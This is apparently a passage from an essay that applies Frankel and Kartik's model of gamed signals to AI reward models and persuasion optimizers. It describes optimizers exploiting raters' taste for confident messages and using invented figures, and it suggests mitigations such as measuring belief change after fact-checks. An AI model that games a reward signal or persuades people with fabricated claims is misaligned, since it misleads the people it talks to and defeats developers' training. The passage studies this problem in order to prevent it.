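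Frankel and Kartik's model describes a receiver of this kind, who sets a weight, observes how senders respond, fits a new weight to the new data, and repeats. In their illustration, the weight starts at 1 and settles at 0.7. Their formula implies that k, which measures how easy the signal is to game, is then about 0.94. The successive weights are 1, 0.53, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.74, each closer to 0.7 than the last. If the signal is much easier to game, the process never settles. When k is 10, a receiver who uses only the latest data alternates between weights of 0.99 and 0.01. When the receiver trusts the cue, senders game it so much that it looks worthless in the new data. The receiver then ignores the cue, senders stop gaming it, and it looks reliable again.

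A developer who retrained a reward model only on the newest messages could see the same swings, with the model favouring confidence in one round and not in the next. Training on data from several rounds together should dampen the swings. Frankel and Kartik also prove that a receiver does better by committing to a weight below the one that the data support, because giving confidence less credit discourages senders from faking it. In their illustration the better weight is about 0.6, which by the formula above reduces the receiver's average squared error by about 9%.

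The model has only one signal and treats all gaming as useless effort, so it can't predict whether an optimizer that loses one cue will improve its arguments or look for another cue. That depends on the new raters' judgements. If they still change their views more in response to confident messages, retraining will teach the reward model to favour confidence again. If they now discount confidence but can't judge the reasons given, retraining will remove that cue and reward whichever cue they haven't yet learned to discount.

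Facebook succeeded against clickbait by measuring how long readers stayed, since more data on clicks would have shown that curiosity still attracted them. Developers of a persuasion optimizer could make a similar correction by measuring how far people's views had moved both at the end of a conversation and again after they had seen the claims checked or heard from the other side. The invented figures for Station Road would then start to lower the optimizer's score, even with readers who could never have spotted them on their own.
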